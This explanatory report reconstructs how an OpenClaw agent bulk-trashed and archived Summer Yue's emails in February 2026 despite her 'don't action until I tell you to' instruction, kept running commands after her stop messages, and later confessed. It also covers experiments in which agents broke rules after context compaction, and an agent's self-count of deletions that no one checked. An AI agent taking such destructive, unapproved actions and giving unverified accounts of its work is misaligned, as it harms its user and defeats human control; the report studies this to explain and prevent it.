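# Summer Yue's OpenClaw email deletion and Meta's March 2026 Sev 1 data exposure

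## AI agents, OpenClaw and the people and systems involved

In February and March 2026, two AI agents acted without the expected approval from people at the technology company Meta. An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses and carries out actions through software tools. In February, an agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In March, another agent posted technical advice on an internal Meta forum, and the incident ended with sensitive company and user data accessible to employees who were not authorised to see it.

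The two incidents involved different agents. In February, Yue was running OpenClaw, which is free public software, on her own computer. Anyone can read OpenClaw's code and manual, so an outsider can follow that case through the software step by step. The March agent was a private tool that Meta had built for its staff. The Information, the technology news outlet that first reported the March incident, called the tool "similar to OpenClaw", but OpenClaw's settings and faults are not evidence of how Meta's tool works.

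### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or delete a file. An agent wraps the model in an ordinary program that treats some of the model's output as commands and carries them out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its agent software as a loop in which the model works on the prompt, calls a tool, gets the result back, and repeats these steps until it has finished the task.

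For example, a user might ask an agent to find last week's museum newsletter and archive it. The program combines its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the conversation so far into one long text and sends it to the model. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured request to search the mailbox for "museum". The program runs the search, adds the two messages it finds to the conversation, with their dates and ID numbers, and sends the whole longer text back to the model. The model then replies with a call to archive the message with the right date, and the program archives it and adds a line confirming this. On the third pass, the model writes an ordinary sentence to the user with no tool call, so the loop stops.

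In this example, the user wrote one message and the model ran three times. A larger job can take hundreds of runs for a single request. On each run, the model works only from the text it receives and has no separate memory of the request. If the request had dropped out of that text after the search, the model would have had the two museum emails but no record of what the user wanted done with them.

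*Agent loop*, a page in OpenClaw's current documentation, lists the loop's stages as receiving the message, assembling the context, inference (the model producing its output), running tools, streaming the reply and saving the record. OpenClaw handles turns within a conversation one at a time. A message that arrives while the agent is busy joins a queue, and a setting determines whether it steers the current work, waits its turn or interrupts.

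The harm a wrong tool call can do depends on which tools the agent has. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, asked his own OpenClaw agent to list its tools. The list included reading, writing and editing files, searching the web, controlling a browser and running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. With shell commands, the agent can start any program that the owner could start from the keyboard, including email programs that accept typed commands to search for or delete messages.

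### Tokens and the context window

Language models handle text in tokens, units that average about three-quarters of an English word. OpenClaw's *Compaction*, another documentation page, equates 160,000 characters with about 40,000 tokens, or four characters per token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's replies and every tool result all count towards it.

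Tool results can take up most of an agent's context window. A 300-word email is roughly 400 tokens, so an agent that opens 40 of them in a test account adds 16,000 tokens to its conversation, which fits easily in a window of, say, 200,000. In a real inbox, the same agent would fill that window after about 500 emails, and the user's description of the task would be a few dozen tokens at the start. When a conversation nears the limit, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary so that the rest fits. Its developers call this compaction.

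### Approval by instruction and approval by software

An approval step is a point at which an agent must wait for a person's consent. The easiest way to add one is to type an instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything." This becomes part of the conversation, and the model will usually comply because developers train models to follow instructions. But the program that runs the tools does not check tool calls against the instruction, so if the model writes a delete call anyway, the program runs it.

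The other way is to build the approval step into the program. When the model writes a delete call, the program holds it, shows it to a person, and runs it only if that person agrees. This works even if the model has misread or lost the instruction.

OpenClaw starts every run by giving the model a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that includes some safety reminders from the developers. A change to OpenClaw's documentation describes those reminders as "advisory" and says they "guide model behavior but do not enforce policy". For enforcement, the developers point to tool restrictions, command approvals and sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), all of which the owner can switch off. The documentation is describing the built-in reminders, but a request typed into the chat is also just text for the model. A chat request is arguably weaker, because compaction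 can shorten the part of the conversation that contains it, whereas the program rebuilds the system prompt for every run, according to OpenClaw's *System prompt*.

OpenClaw already had software-enforced approval at the time of the February incident. The 21 February version of its *Exec approvals* (2026) describes how this worked for shell commands. The owner can block all commands, allow only programs on a list, or allow everything. A separate setting determines whether the software asks for consent every time, only for programs missing from the list, or never. When it asks, a dialog shows the full command and the folder it would run in, and the owner can allow it once, allow it always or deny it. If nobody answers in time, the software denies the request. The owner can also have requests sent to a chat app and answer them from a phone.

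This protection had gaps, at least on paper. The list identifies programs by their location on the disk, regardless of what a given command does. An owner who chose "always allow" for a harmless search by an email program would, it seems, also have allowed that program's deletions, unless the software was set to ask every time. The most permissive policy skips approvals entirely. By spring 2026, OpenClaw's security page gave that policy, with no prompts, as the default for a single trusted user, and OpenClaw defended it there as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). This doesn't establish what the default was in February, because the corresponding list in the OpenClaw (2026) security page of 26 February describes approvals as "guardrails for operator intent" and does not mention the default.

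### OpenClaw's origin and design

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had founded the software company PSPDFKit, released OpenClaw in November 2025. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the code repository to 24 November. According to Steinberger's post on the OpenClaw website, the program began as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay" and was then named Clawd (or Clawdbot), a pun on Claude, until Anthropic's lawyers objected. It became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. News stories from that winter use all of these names for what is essentially one program.

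OpenClaw's central component, the gateway, runs continuously on a machine that the user controls and connects chat apps to the model and the tools. The machine can be a laptop or a rented server, though many early users bought a Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer, and left it on at home. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* also requires a key to Anthropic's model service and WhatsApp on the user's phone, to which the agent connects as a linked device. The user then messages the agent much as they would a friend.

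In this arrangement, the phone only carries messages. The agent runs on the computer at home, so closing the app on the phone doesn't affect it. OpenClaw's code recognises certain messages, called abort phrases, as orders to stop, and it also handles commands that begin with a slash, such as "/compact". It passes any other text to the model to interpret.

The model usually runs elsewhere. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the defaults and says OpenClaw also supports models from Google, OpenAI and other developers. Two people with the same copy of OpenClaw may therefore have agents of quite different ability. The article also describes a set of plain text files that serve as the agent's long-term memory. One holds facts about the user, another holds the rules for the agent's behaviour, and a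 third specifies when it should connect to various applications. Both the user and the agent can edit these files, including the one with the rules.

OpenClaw can act without waiting for a message. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes a background program that wakes at intervals, reads files, sends emails and runs commands while its owner sleeps. This autonomy is a large part of the appeal, but it requires the owner to give OpenClaw access to their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026), a site that covers computer crime, observed that OpenClaw is most useful with "complete access to your digital life". Federico Viticci, the founder of MacStories, ran his on a Mac mini with a Claude model, talked to it over Telegram, and connected it to his Gmail account, music and lights. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports people using it to send emails, summarise their inboxes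 and check in for flights. A friend of the article's writer planned to give an agent a prepaid credit card with a $100 limit, which would hold whatever the model did, but most of the access that users granted had no such limit.

The project became popular in late January, after a post on the technology forum Hacker News. Steinberger counted two million visitors to the project in one week, and by 30 January more than 117,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub had starred it, roughly a public bookmark. *Agents Unleashed* reports that Mac minis sold out. Some of the attention came from Moltbook, a social network on which OpenClaw agents posted to one another while people watched. Willison took the rush as a sign that people wanted an assistant of this kind. On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after the software.

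Warnings came just as early. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, on 30 January, Willison named this class of software his pick for "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster". He was worried about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page and the model obeys them. Much of the security advice from those weeks also focused on outside attackers, and the usual precaution was to run the agent on a separate machine. This protects the files on the owner's main computer but not an email account, because the messages sit on the provider's servers and an agent with the login can delete them from anywhere. Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini, and her account of what went wrong involves no attacker.

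### Summer Yue and Meta Superintelligence Labs

Yue's deleted emails became news in large part because of her job, which 404 Media put in its headline, *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*. Outlets give her title as director of alignment or director of safety and alignment, but all of them place her at Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, created that division on 30 June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he combined the company's AI businesses and projects in it and appointed Alexandr Wang, until then head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, as Meta's first chief AI officer. The division's stated goal is to build superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. The labs train Meta's large language models, carry out longer-term research, build AI products and run the underlying computing infrastructure.

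Yue, an unusually well-informed OpenClaw user, also came from Scale AI. *Summer Yue*, an entry in the online encyclopedia IQ.wiki and not the most reliable source, lists her as vice-president of research and director of safety and standards there. According to the site's timeline, she began her career at Google in 2018, where she worked on language models including Gemini, and joined Meta in July 2025. At Scale AI she founded a laboratory that tested models, partly by red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

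Summer Yue's field at Meta is model behaviour. Felix Binder, a researcher on the alignment team at Meta's labs, studies the psychology and character of models and wants to shape their values early in training, according to *Felix Binder*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. This work is very different from maintaining the software tools that Meta's engineers use or deciding which employees can open which data. The people in the March incident were an engineer who used the in-house agent and a colleague who had asked a question on the forum. The Information named neither of them.

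## February 2026: an OpenClaw agent deletes Summer Yue's emails

Almost all the public information about the February incident comes from Yue herself. She described it in a series of posts on X, with screenshots of her chat with the agent, and the press worked from those. Her first post went up at 03:26 UTC on Monday 23 February, which was 7:26 on Sunday evening in California. That time comes from the post's ID number, which encodes the moment of posting and which the news site ForkLog reproduced. Reports that give either day are therefore correct. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, on the technology site Futurism, dates the post to Sunday, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, gives Monday.

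### From the toy inbox to the real one

For weeks, Yue had let OpenClaw sort what she called her "toy inbox", a small mailbox with nothing important in it. The agent suggested what to archive or delete and left the decision to her. It did this well enough to gain her trust, she wrote in a later post.

Yue seems to have been casual about moving the agent to a real inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she added her personal one. She told it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and added, "don't action until I tell you to." Landymore reports that she sent this over WhatsApp.

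Many reports give Yue's instruction as "confirm before acting", the wording of her first post, but that looks like shorthand. The message she later quoted in full was stricter, because it asked only for suggestions. The agent had not been asked to delete anything, even with confirmation, so the correct result would have been a list.

Yue said that her real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her instruction when the software summarised the conversation.

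### Three minutes of messages

Willison reposted one of the screenshots on his blog with a detailed description. Most of the agent's side of the chat is shell commands, which OpenClaw displayed as it ran them. One command searched the inbox using "gog", a command-line program for Gmail. Others specified the email address to use, which Yue had partly blanked out.

Several commands included comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. One read "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages already on the agent's keep list. Another read "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it", and a third read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

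At 6:00 PM Yue asked the agent what was going on and whether it could describe what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. OpenClaw's code would apparently have halted the agent if she had sent "stop" by itself, but she never did.

The agent's lines, such as "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it", are comments attached to its commands. They aren't addressed to Yue or written in response to her messages, and they might well have read the same if she had sent nothing. Landymore instead describes a quarrel in which the agent answers her orders with these lines and is "blowing her off".

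Yue then ran to the Mac mini, "like I was defusing a bomb", and forced all the programs running on it to quit. The screenshot covers about three minutes of the episode. It is unclear how long the agent had been deleting emails before she noticed, or how long it continued after 6:03.

### The agent's apology

Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her telling it not to act without approval. "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," the agent replied, adding that she was right to be upset. It said it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails" without first showing her the plan or getting her OK. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* has the fullest text of the exchange.

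The reply also described a new hard rule in the agent's memory, requiring it to show its plan and get explicit approval before executing it. Tom's Hardware identifies the memory file as MEMORY.md. Dataconomy adds that the rule prohibits autonomous bulk operations. The reply ended with an apology and a promise that it wouldn't happen again.

The agent's "I remember" is only weak evidence against Yue's explanation that the instruction had disappeared, because it doesn't establish that the agent had the instruction in its context while it was deleting. Yue's question restated the instruction, so it was in the model's context when it answered, and a model can produce a fluent confession without any record of what was in its context an hour earlier.

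The new rule deserves similar caution because it was another written instruction. It would survive compaction, but nothing in the exchange suggests that Yue's copy of OpenClaw would now block a delete command. Landymore worried that she, or someone like her, "might actually take the bot at its word".

### How many emails, and whether they were recoverable

In her quoted posts, Yue does not say how many emails the agent deleted. She wrote of watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox", which describes a deletion in progress, but Goldman and Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* both reported that it had deleted her "entire inbox". Ahmed (2026) reported in Fortune's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, repeated the claim on the main stage of Mobile World Congress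 in Barcelona.

The screenshots suggest a smaller loss. The agent's stated plan was to keep everything from 15 February onwards and everything on its keep list. Yue told the agent that it had kept going until she killed the processes, so it probably never finished.

The best available figure for the number of emails affected is "hundreds", which comes from the agent's apology and covers archived messages as well as trashed ones. That figure is a language model's description of its own work, and nobody has published a count from the mailbox itself. TechBriefly (2026) and Dataconomy both put the number at more than 200, which is consistent with the apology but appears neither there nor in Yue's quoted posts. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* says "thousands of messages" vanished and calls them her professional correspondence. Both details look wrong,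 since the agent said "hundreds" and Tom's Hardware describes the account as personal.

Two public catalogues of AI incidents also disagree. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states in its heading that the agent "tried" to delete Yue's emails. An editor created the entry on 18 June, almost four months after the event, and it cites only one news report, from Business Insider. "Tried" is too weak, because Yue told the agent that it had been deleting her emails, and the agent agreed. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and classes this as realised harm to property. That is closer to the evidence, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the OECD labels the text as AI-generated and its monitor draws on news stories.

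Whether the emails were permanently deleted depends on the commands the agent ran. The agent described trashing mail in its comment, and trashing and archiving mail in its apology. Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days before permanently deleting them, and archived messages leave the inbox but stay in the account. So if the agent did what it described, Yue could have restored the trashed emails that evening, although finding the wrongly archived ones might have been tedious. "Nuke" could conceivably refer to permanent deletion, but nothing else in the published exchange does. Neither Yue, in her quoted posts, nor the press mentioned whether she recovered the emails.

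### "Rookie mistake"

Ahmed reported that Yue's first post had close to 10 million views by 5 March. Michael Kove, a software developer, replied to ask whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose or had made a rookie mistake. "Rookie mistake tbh," she answered. "Turns out alignment researchers aren't immune to misalignment." She said that "real inboxes hit different" and that weeks of success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident.

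This is a fair diagnosis. The toy inbox was probably too small to trigger the compaction she blamed for the failure, so testing on it for more weeks wouldn't have helped.

She had also taken a precaution that most reports left out. When another user suggested that the agent might have been told to be proactive, Yue replied that she had already deleted every such line she could find in its instruction files. Her account of the cause was still preliminary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the rest of her reply: "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet."

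Much of the criticism was about her job. Gizmodo found it "not exactly reassuring" that someone responsible for keeping AI systems within guidelines had made a novice's error. Crawford, who wrongly called her Meta's "head of AI safety", said that if Yue was having problems, everyone should be asking how developers test these systems and how people can delegate to them safely. Elon Musk posted a picture of a person handing a rifle to an ape, with the caption "People giving OpenClaw root access to their entire life". Root access is the highest level of control over a computer. IBTimes UK took the phrase literally, but an agent can empty a mailbox with just the email login.

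Commenters on the technology forum Slashdot, responding to *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), were harsher. Some insulted her, and some would have fired her. Commenters also argued that she should have kept backups and that an assistant should get only the access its task requires. Others defended her, at least in part. One pointed out that human assistants routinely have full control of their employers' mailboxes, and another that she had tried the agent on an isolated account first.

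Of the suggestions in that thread, duplicating the account and running the agent on the copy best addresses her mistake. The copy would have had the volume of email that the toy inbox lacked, and a wrong deletion there would have left her real inbox intact.

Some of Goldman's interviewees put more of the blame on the state of the technology. Yoav Shoham, a cofounder of AI21 Labs, said agents were fine for jobs that are "fairly simple and fairly low-stakes with high tolerance for error". Yue's request, as worded, met that standard because a bad list of suggestions does no damage. The risk came from the agent's ability to delete emails, which it didn't need to make suggestions.

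### Doubts about the story

Some people wondered whether the episode had really happened. PC Gamer raised the question because Yue's screenshots don show her trying a plain "stop". Its writer thought that would be the first thing to try, but acknowledged that people panic. Several Slashdot readers suspected a publicity stunt. A Tom's Hardware reader found the timing suspicious because OpenAI, a competitor of Meta, had just hired OpenClaw's creator.

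These grounds are weak. Two of her messages contain the word "stop", and someone who thinks of the agent as a conversation partner could easily write "Stop don't do anything". The post would have been an odd attack on a competitor, because she blamed herself and drew ridicule of her own expertise. The commands in the screenshot are also the sort an OpenClaw agent would run to clear a Gmail account. Other users had similar trouble. The Daily Star cites a Bloomberg report that an agent with access to software engineer Chris Boyd's iMessage account sent more than 500 unsolicited messages.

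The story is probably true, but it relies on Yue's word and on images she selected. As far as the coverage shows, she has not released the session log, which would contain every command with its result and the summary that compaction produced. Her quoted posts don't give the model behind the agent, the version of OpenClaw, its context limit or her settings for command approvals. One Slashdot reader asked about the model, since many people run OpenClaw on weak ones. No outside investigator has published a technical report.

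Because of these gaps, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to rely on Yue's posts and a press report for the facts of the incident when they staged a similar inbox clean-up in August. *Lost in Context Compaction*, their paper, calls it a "reported" incident. They ran the agent on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, and filled a mailbox with 460 emails so that it would be large enough to force a compaction. Most of the emails came from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron.

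## Why the agent lost its instruction and did not stop

Yue had asked only for suggestions, but the agent deleted emails and kept going when she told it to stop. The two failures had different causes. Yue blamed the deletions on compaction, which fits OpenClaw's documentation and several later experiments, although nobody has confirmed it from the records of her session. The agent kept going because OpenClaw's code stopped it only in response to a few exact messages, and she sent none of them.

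### How compaction worked in February 2026

OpenClaw ran its agents on a software package called Pi, and Pi decided when to compact. According to OpenClaw's *Session Management & Compaction (Deep Dive)* (2026), last edited on 25 February, Pi did so after a completed turn if

context tokens > context window − reserve

The reserve leaves room for the next prompt and the model's answer. Pi set it at 16,384 tokens, but OpenClaw raised any reserve below 20,000 tokens to 20,000, so an agent with a 200,000-token window would compact its conversation at 180,000 tokens. Pi also compacted the conversation when a model rejected a request as too long, then retried the request.

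The process had four steps:

1. About 4,000 tokens before the threshold, OpenClaw ran a hidden turn called a memory flush, which prompted the model to save lasting notes to a file on disk.
2. At the threshold, a model wrote a summary of the older part of the conversation.
3. The most recent messages, about 20,000 tokens of them by default, stayed word for word.
4. On later runs, the model received the summary and the recent messages in place of the whole conversation.

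The full transcript stayed on disk, but OpenClaw no longer sent the older part to the model.

Most users would not have noticed any of this. According to OpenClaw's compaction page from that month, a notice appeared only in verbose mode, and users could look up a counter with the command "/status". Yue may have seen the notice. Her screenshots show the agent's shell commands, and OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a later help page, says that most such messages appear only with verbose mode or a similar setting on.

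After compaction, an early instruction could reach the model only through the summary or a file. The files were a weak backup. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a paper that reports experiments with OpenClaw agents, describes two kinds of memory file. OpenClaw added MEMORY.md, which held long-term facts and preferences, to the model's context in private chats. The daily logs, where the memory flush typically put its notes, seem to have reached the model only if the agent followed an instruction to read them. So the flush could have saved Yue's instruction to that day's log without the model ever seeing it again. *Agents of Chaos* found memory from one session to the next "fairly unreliable" in practice.

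### An illustration with 50 and 3,000 emails

The figures here are illustrative and do not come from Yue's mailbox. Suppose the model has a 200,000-token window and each email takes up 500 tokens. A toy inbox of 50 emails adds 25,000 tokens to the conversation, far below the compaction threshold of 180,000. The agent could sort that inbox every day in a fresh session without ever compacting the conversation.

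An inbox of 3,000 emails comes to 1.5 million tokens. The agent reaches the compaction threshold after about 360 emails. Compaction then leaves 20,000 tokens of recent messages and a short summary, so the agent can read about 320 more emails before the next compaction. The whole inbox takes about nine compactions, or ten counting the standing instructions and the agent's own output.

If a job requires ten compactions and each has a 95% chance of keeping the user's instruction intact, the chance that the instruction survives all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance of losing it during the job, even though the loss rate per compaction is only 5%. A lost instruction usually stays lost because the model writes each new summary from the previous one, which no longer contains it.

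### Experiments on instruction loss

Three groups measured in 2026 how often instructions survive compaction. Most of their figures were well below 95%.

The closest match to Yue's case is the staged inbox clean-up by Wang and colleagues. Their agent could list, read and delete emails, and the delete tool had no approval step. They asked the agent to suggest deletions but told it "don't act until I tell you to". When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it with Pi's summary prompt. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going" and never approved a deletion.

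The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the user's condition. The summary kept the condition in only 25 of the 100 sessions. All 100 sessions continued from the same 20 summaries, so the effective sample is smaller than 100.

Wang and colleagues also planted instructions in a wider range of long conversations and shortened the conversations in several ways. On average, 17% of the instructions survived. One likely reason is that summaries barely grow with the conversation. In one set of tests, they averaged 533 tokens for a 10,000-token conversation and 631 tokens for a 100,000-token one. An instruction's position also mattered. With Pi's prompt, the summaries kept 36% of instructions from the user's first message and 80% of those from the last. Yue's instruction came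 before a huge inbox, which is about the worst position for an instruction to survive.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Each test began with the rule, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke a rule when the whole conversation was in view. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of tests. The rate ranged from 0% for one model to 59% for two others.

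Chen's most convincing evidence that the missing rule caused the failure is a test on a single model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, but never when Chen put it back into the same summary. The model also followed the rule in a long conversation that Chen hadn't compacted, so length alone didn't explain the failure.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for ordinary company policies, but only 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing someone's social security number. Yue's instruction belongs with the company policies, because email agents normally delete old newsletters unless told to wait. However, Chen used very short summaries, so the 30% figure is probably too high for ordinary use. When Chen increased the summary limit from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to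 88%.

Stronger models also lost rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave leading models from early 2026 long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary had lost 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth had lost 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, losing 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. The models lost rules even though the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it doesn't need the rules to do so.

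The multiplication in the illustration is only a rough guide. If every compaction lost 31% of the remaining rules, as the first one did, under 3% would be left after ten. About 36% were actually left, partly because some models kept most of the rules while others dropped almost all of them early on.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people had given an agent 269 instructions. The next summary kept 81% of them, compared with 17% in the tests by Wang and colleagues, who used mostly smaller models and often lengthened conversations by joining separate ones on similar topics. But the summaries of the coding sessions lost 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6% of those about which features to build. That 37% loss rate is high enough to make Yue's account believable.

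### How well Yue's explanation holds up

Compaction explains why the agent succeeded for weeks with a small inbox but failed on the first large one. It also fits the commands in Willison's description of the screenshot, which were meant to remove old mail and spare the keep list but left out the condition to wait. In an example session from Wang and colleagues, the summary likewise changed a request to suggest deletions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails.

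Yue's agent was already archiving old mail in her other accounts when she added her personal inbox. A summary that merged the two jobs could have made it look as if the agent had permission to archive mail there too. This is a guess, but summarizing could easily introduce that mistake.

The agent may still have had the instruction and disobeyed it. Its later "Yes, I remember" is only weak evidence of this, but Wang and colleagues did see it happen. When their scripted user repeated the condition right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails. But when the user did not repeat the condition, the agent had lost it in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions. A lost instruction is therefore the more likely explanation for Yue's session too, provided that her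 conversation was compacted.

Yue, or anyone else with her OpenClaw transcript file, could check within minutes whether the compaction summary included her instruction. The file records every compaction, including the summary, the first message that stayed intact and the number of tokens beforehand.

Compaction doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she objected. Her objections were new messages, and compaction would have left new messages intact.

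### Why "STOP OPENCLAW" did not stop it

When a message arrived, OpenClaw's code removed spaces from both ends, changed the text to lower case and compared the result with six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". It also recognised the command "/stop". If the whole message matched, the code halted the agent without sending the message to the model. Any other message went to the model as ordinary text.

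Under this test, "Stop" passed, but "Stop don't do anything" failed because of the extra words, and "Stop!" would have failed because of the exclamation mark. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the first version of the fix that followed, contains both the old list and its replacement. The table shows the results of applying each set of rules to Yue's messages.

| Yue's message | Old rules | First version of the fix | Version 2026.2.24 |
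|---|---|---|---|
| Question about what it was doing (6:00 PM) | Goes to the model | Goes to the model | Goes to the model |
| "Do not do that" (6:01 PM) | Goes to the model | Goes to the model | Halts the agent |
| "Stop don't do anything" (6:02 PM) | Goes to the model | Halts the agent | Halts the agent |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" (6:03 PM) | Goes to the model | Halts the agent | Halts the agent |

A model that read "STOP OPENCLAW" would normally stop, so the code doesn't fully explain what happened. The model may not have received Yue's messages in time. OpenClaw's help page now gives "steer" as the default for messages that arrive while the agent is working, and under that setting the model sees them the next time it runs. Under "followup" and "collect", they wait until the current job is over, and by then the agent would have finished clearing the inbox. Yue's setting and the default in her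 version are unknown. It is also possible that the model read her messages and carried on.

On 23 February, someone replied to Yue on X that "if you had just said “stop” it aborts whatever it’s doing". PC Gamer quoted the reply without naming the person, whose identity remains unverified. OpenClaw's old code supports the claim. The reply also advised sending "stop" several times if several tasks were queued, but this should have been unnecessary because, according to OpenClaw's manual, "/stop" also cleared the session's queue.

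Even if the agent had recognised a stop message, some deletions might have continued. According to the help page, users should separately kill background processes, which are programs the agent has started and left running. One comment in Yue's screenshot read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If the agent had put such a loop in the background, it could have kept running after the agent was halted. Quitting everything on the Mac mini was therefore a sound way to stop the deletions.

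### The fix in version 2026.2.24

OpenClaw's developers quickly wrote a fix. The first version added 14 phrases to the list of stop phrases, including "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "stop don't do anything", and made the code ignore punctuation at the end of a message. It left out "do not do that", and an automatic test confirmed that this phrase would not halt the agent. The developers reversed that decision before the release, and the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) list an exact "do not do that" as a stop message, along with stop words in Spanish, Chinese, Arabic and other languages.

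OpenClaw's release feed lists version 2026.2.24 at 02:59 UTC on 25 February, less than 48 hours after Yue's first post. The release notes entry that includes "stop don't do anything" does not mention her, but the developers must have had her screenshot in mind, since few people would come up with that phrase independently.

The developers kept the rule that the whole message must match. This prevents accidental halts when a user writes something like "stop including the weather in my morning summary", but it also means "Stop, those are my emails" still goes to the model. The later help page lists "halt" but no longer lists "wait", perhaps because people often write "wait" when they only want to add something.

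So the fix covers the phrases one alarmed user typed, plus some close variants, but the next user may choose different words. A stop button is safer, and OpenClaw's web control page already had one, but Yue was using WhatsApp.

### Compaction safeguards in late 2026

OpenClaw has since changed compaction far more than it has changed the stop list. Its current documentation describes several measures that would have helped preserve Yue's instruction.

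Compaction now starts at 75% of the context window or at the old threshold, whichever is lower. With a 200,000-token window, it starts at 150,000 tokens instead of 180,000. The summarising model reads at most about 40,000 tokens of conversation. If the history is longer, OpenClaw fills half of that space with the newest messages and reserves a quarter for the user's older messages, because these contain requests, decisions and corrections. Thousands of emails can therefore no longer displace a short instruction before the model writes its summary.

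OpenClaw also preserves some text without relying on the model's judgement. It adds to the summary a record of up to 6,000 characters that quotes the user's recent messages. It keeps a copy of the request the agent is working on, even through repeated compactions. Yue's request and her condition were in the same message, so this copy would probably have included both.

An optional quality check then examines the summary's structure, its unfinished requests, and exact identifiers such as ID numbers. If the summary fails, the model gets a limited number of attempts to correct it. The documentation describes no check for standing prohibitions such as "don't delete anything", which is neither an unfinished request nor an identifier.

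OpenClaw's documentation describes considerable limits. If the corrections fail, OpenClaw uses the best summary available, a fallback that the documentation calls "deliberately lossy". Older details and pending requests may then disappear from the model's context, although OpenClaw warns the user when this happens. If the summarising model takes too long during an automatic compaction, OpenClaw can drop the older messages without summarising them. The record of the user's messages covers only recent ones, and each compaction replaces it, so keeping a much earlier instruction still depends on the summary. None of the three groups tested this version of compaction.

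### Rule files, software approval and limited access

A user can also protect an instruction by putting it in a permanent file, provided the software adds that file back to the model's context after every compaction. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, re-reads a project's main rule file from disk. Rules that apply only to certain folders are lost in the summary and return only when the agent next opens a matching file. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper about a similar personal agent, notes that reminders added only at the start of a session are gone after compaction.

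Chen found that compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction in the conversation. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, because compaction left that message unchanged. Copying the rule back in after every compaction also reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens.

Few users will write a permanent rule for every job, so Wang and colleagues automated the process. In their system, a small model reads each user message, adds any lasting instruction to a list, and attaches the list to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of instructions, depending on the type of conversation. But they point out that keeping an instruction in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

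Approval enforced by software would have been more reliable. If Yue had set OpenClaw to ask before every shell command, it would have needed her approval for the first deletion, whatever the summary had left out.

It is hard to decide what the user should approve. OpenClaw prompts the user to approve whole commands, and one command can contain a loop that deletes 3,000 emails. Yue would have had to read the code in the dialog to notice. A separate prompt for each email would be clearer, but most people would soon press "allow" without looking. The approval software can also have bugs. Version 2026.2.24 fixed several, including one that let a command run under misleading approval text.

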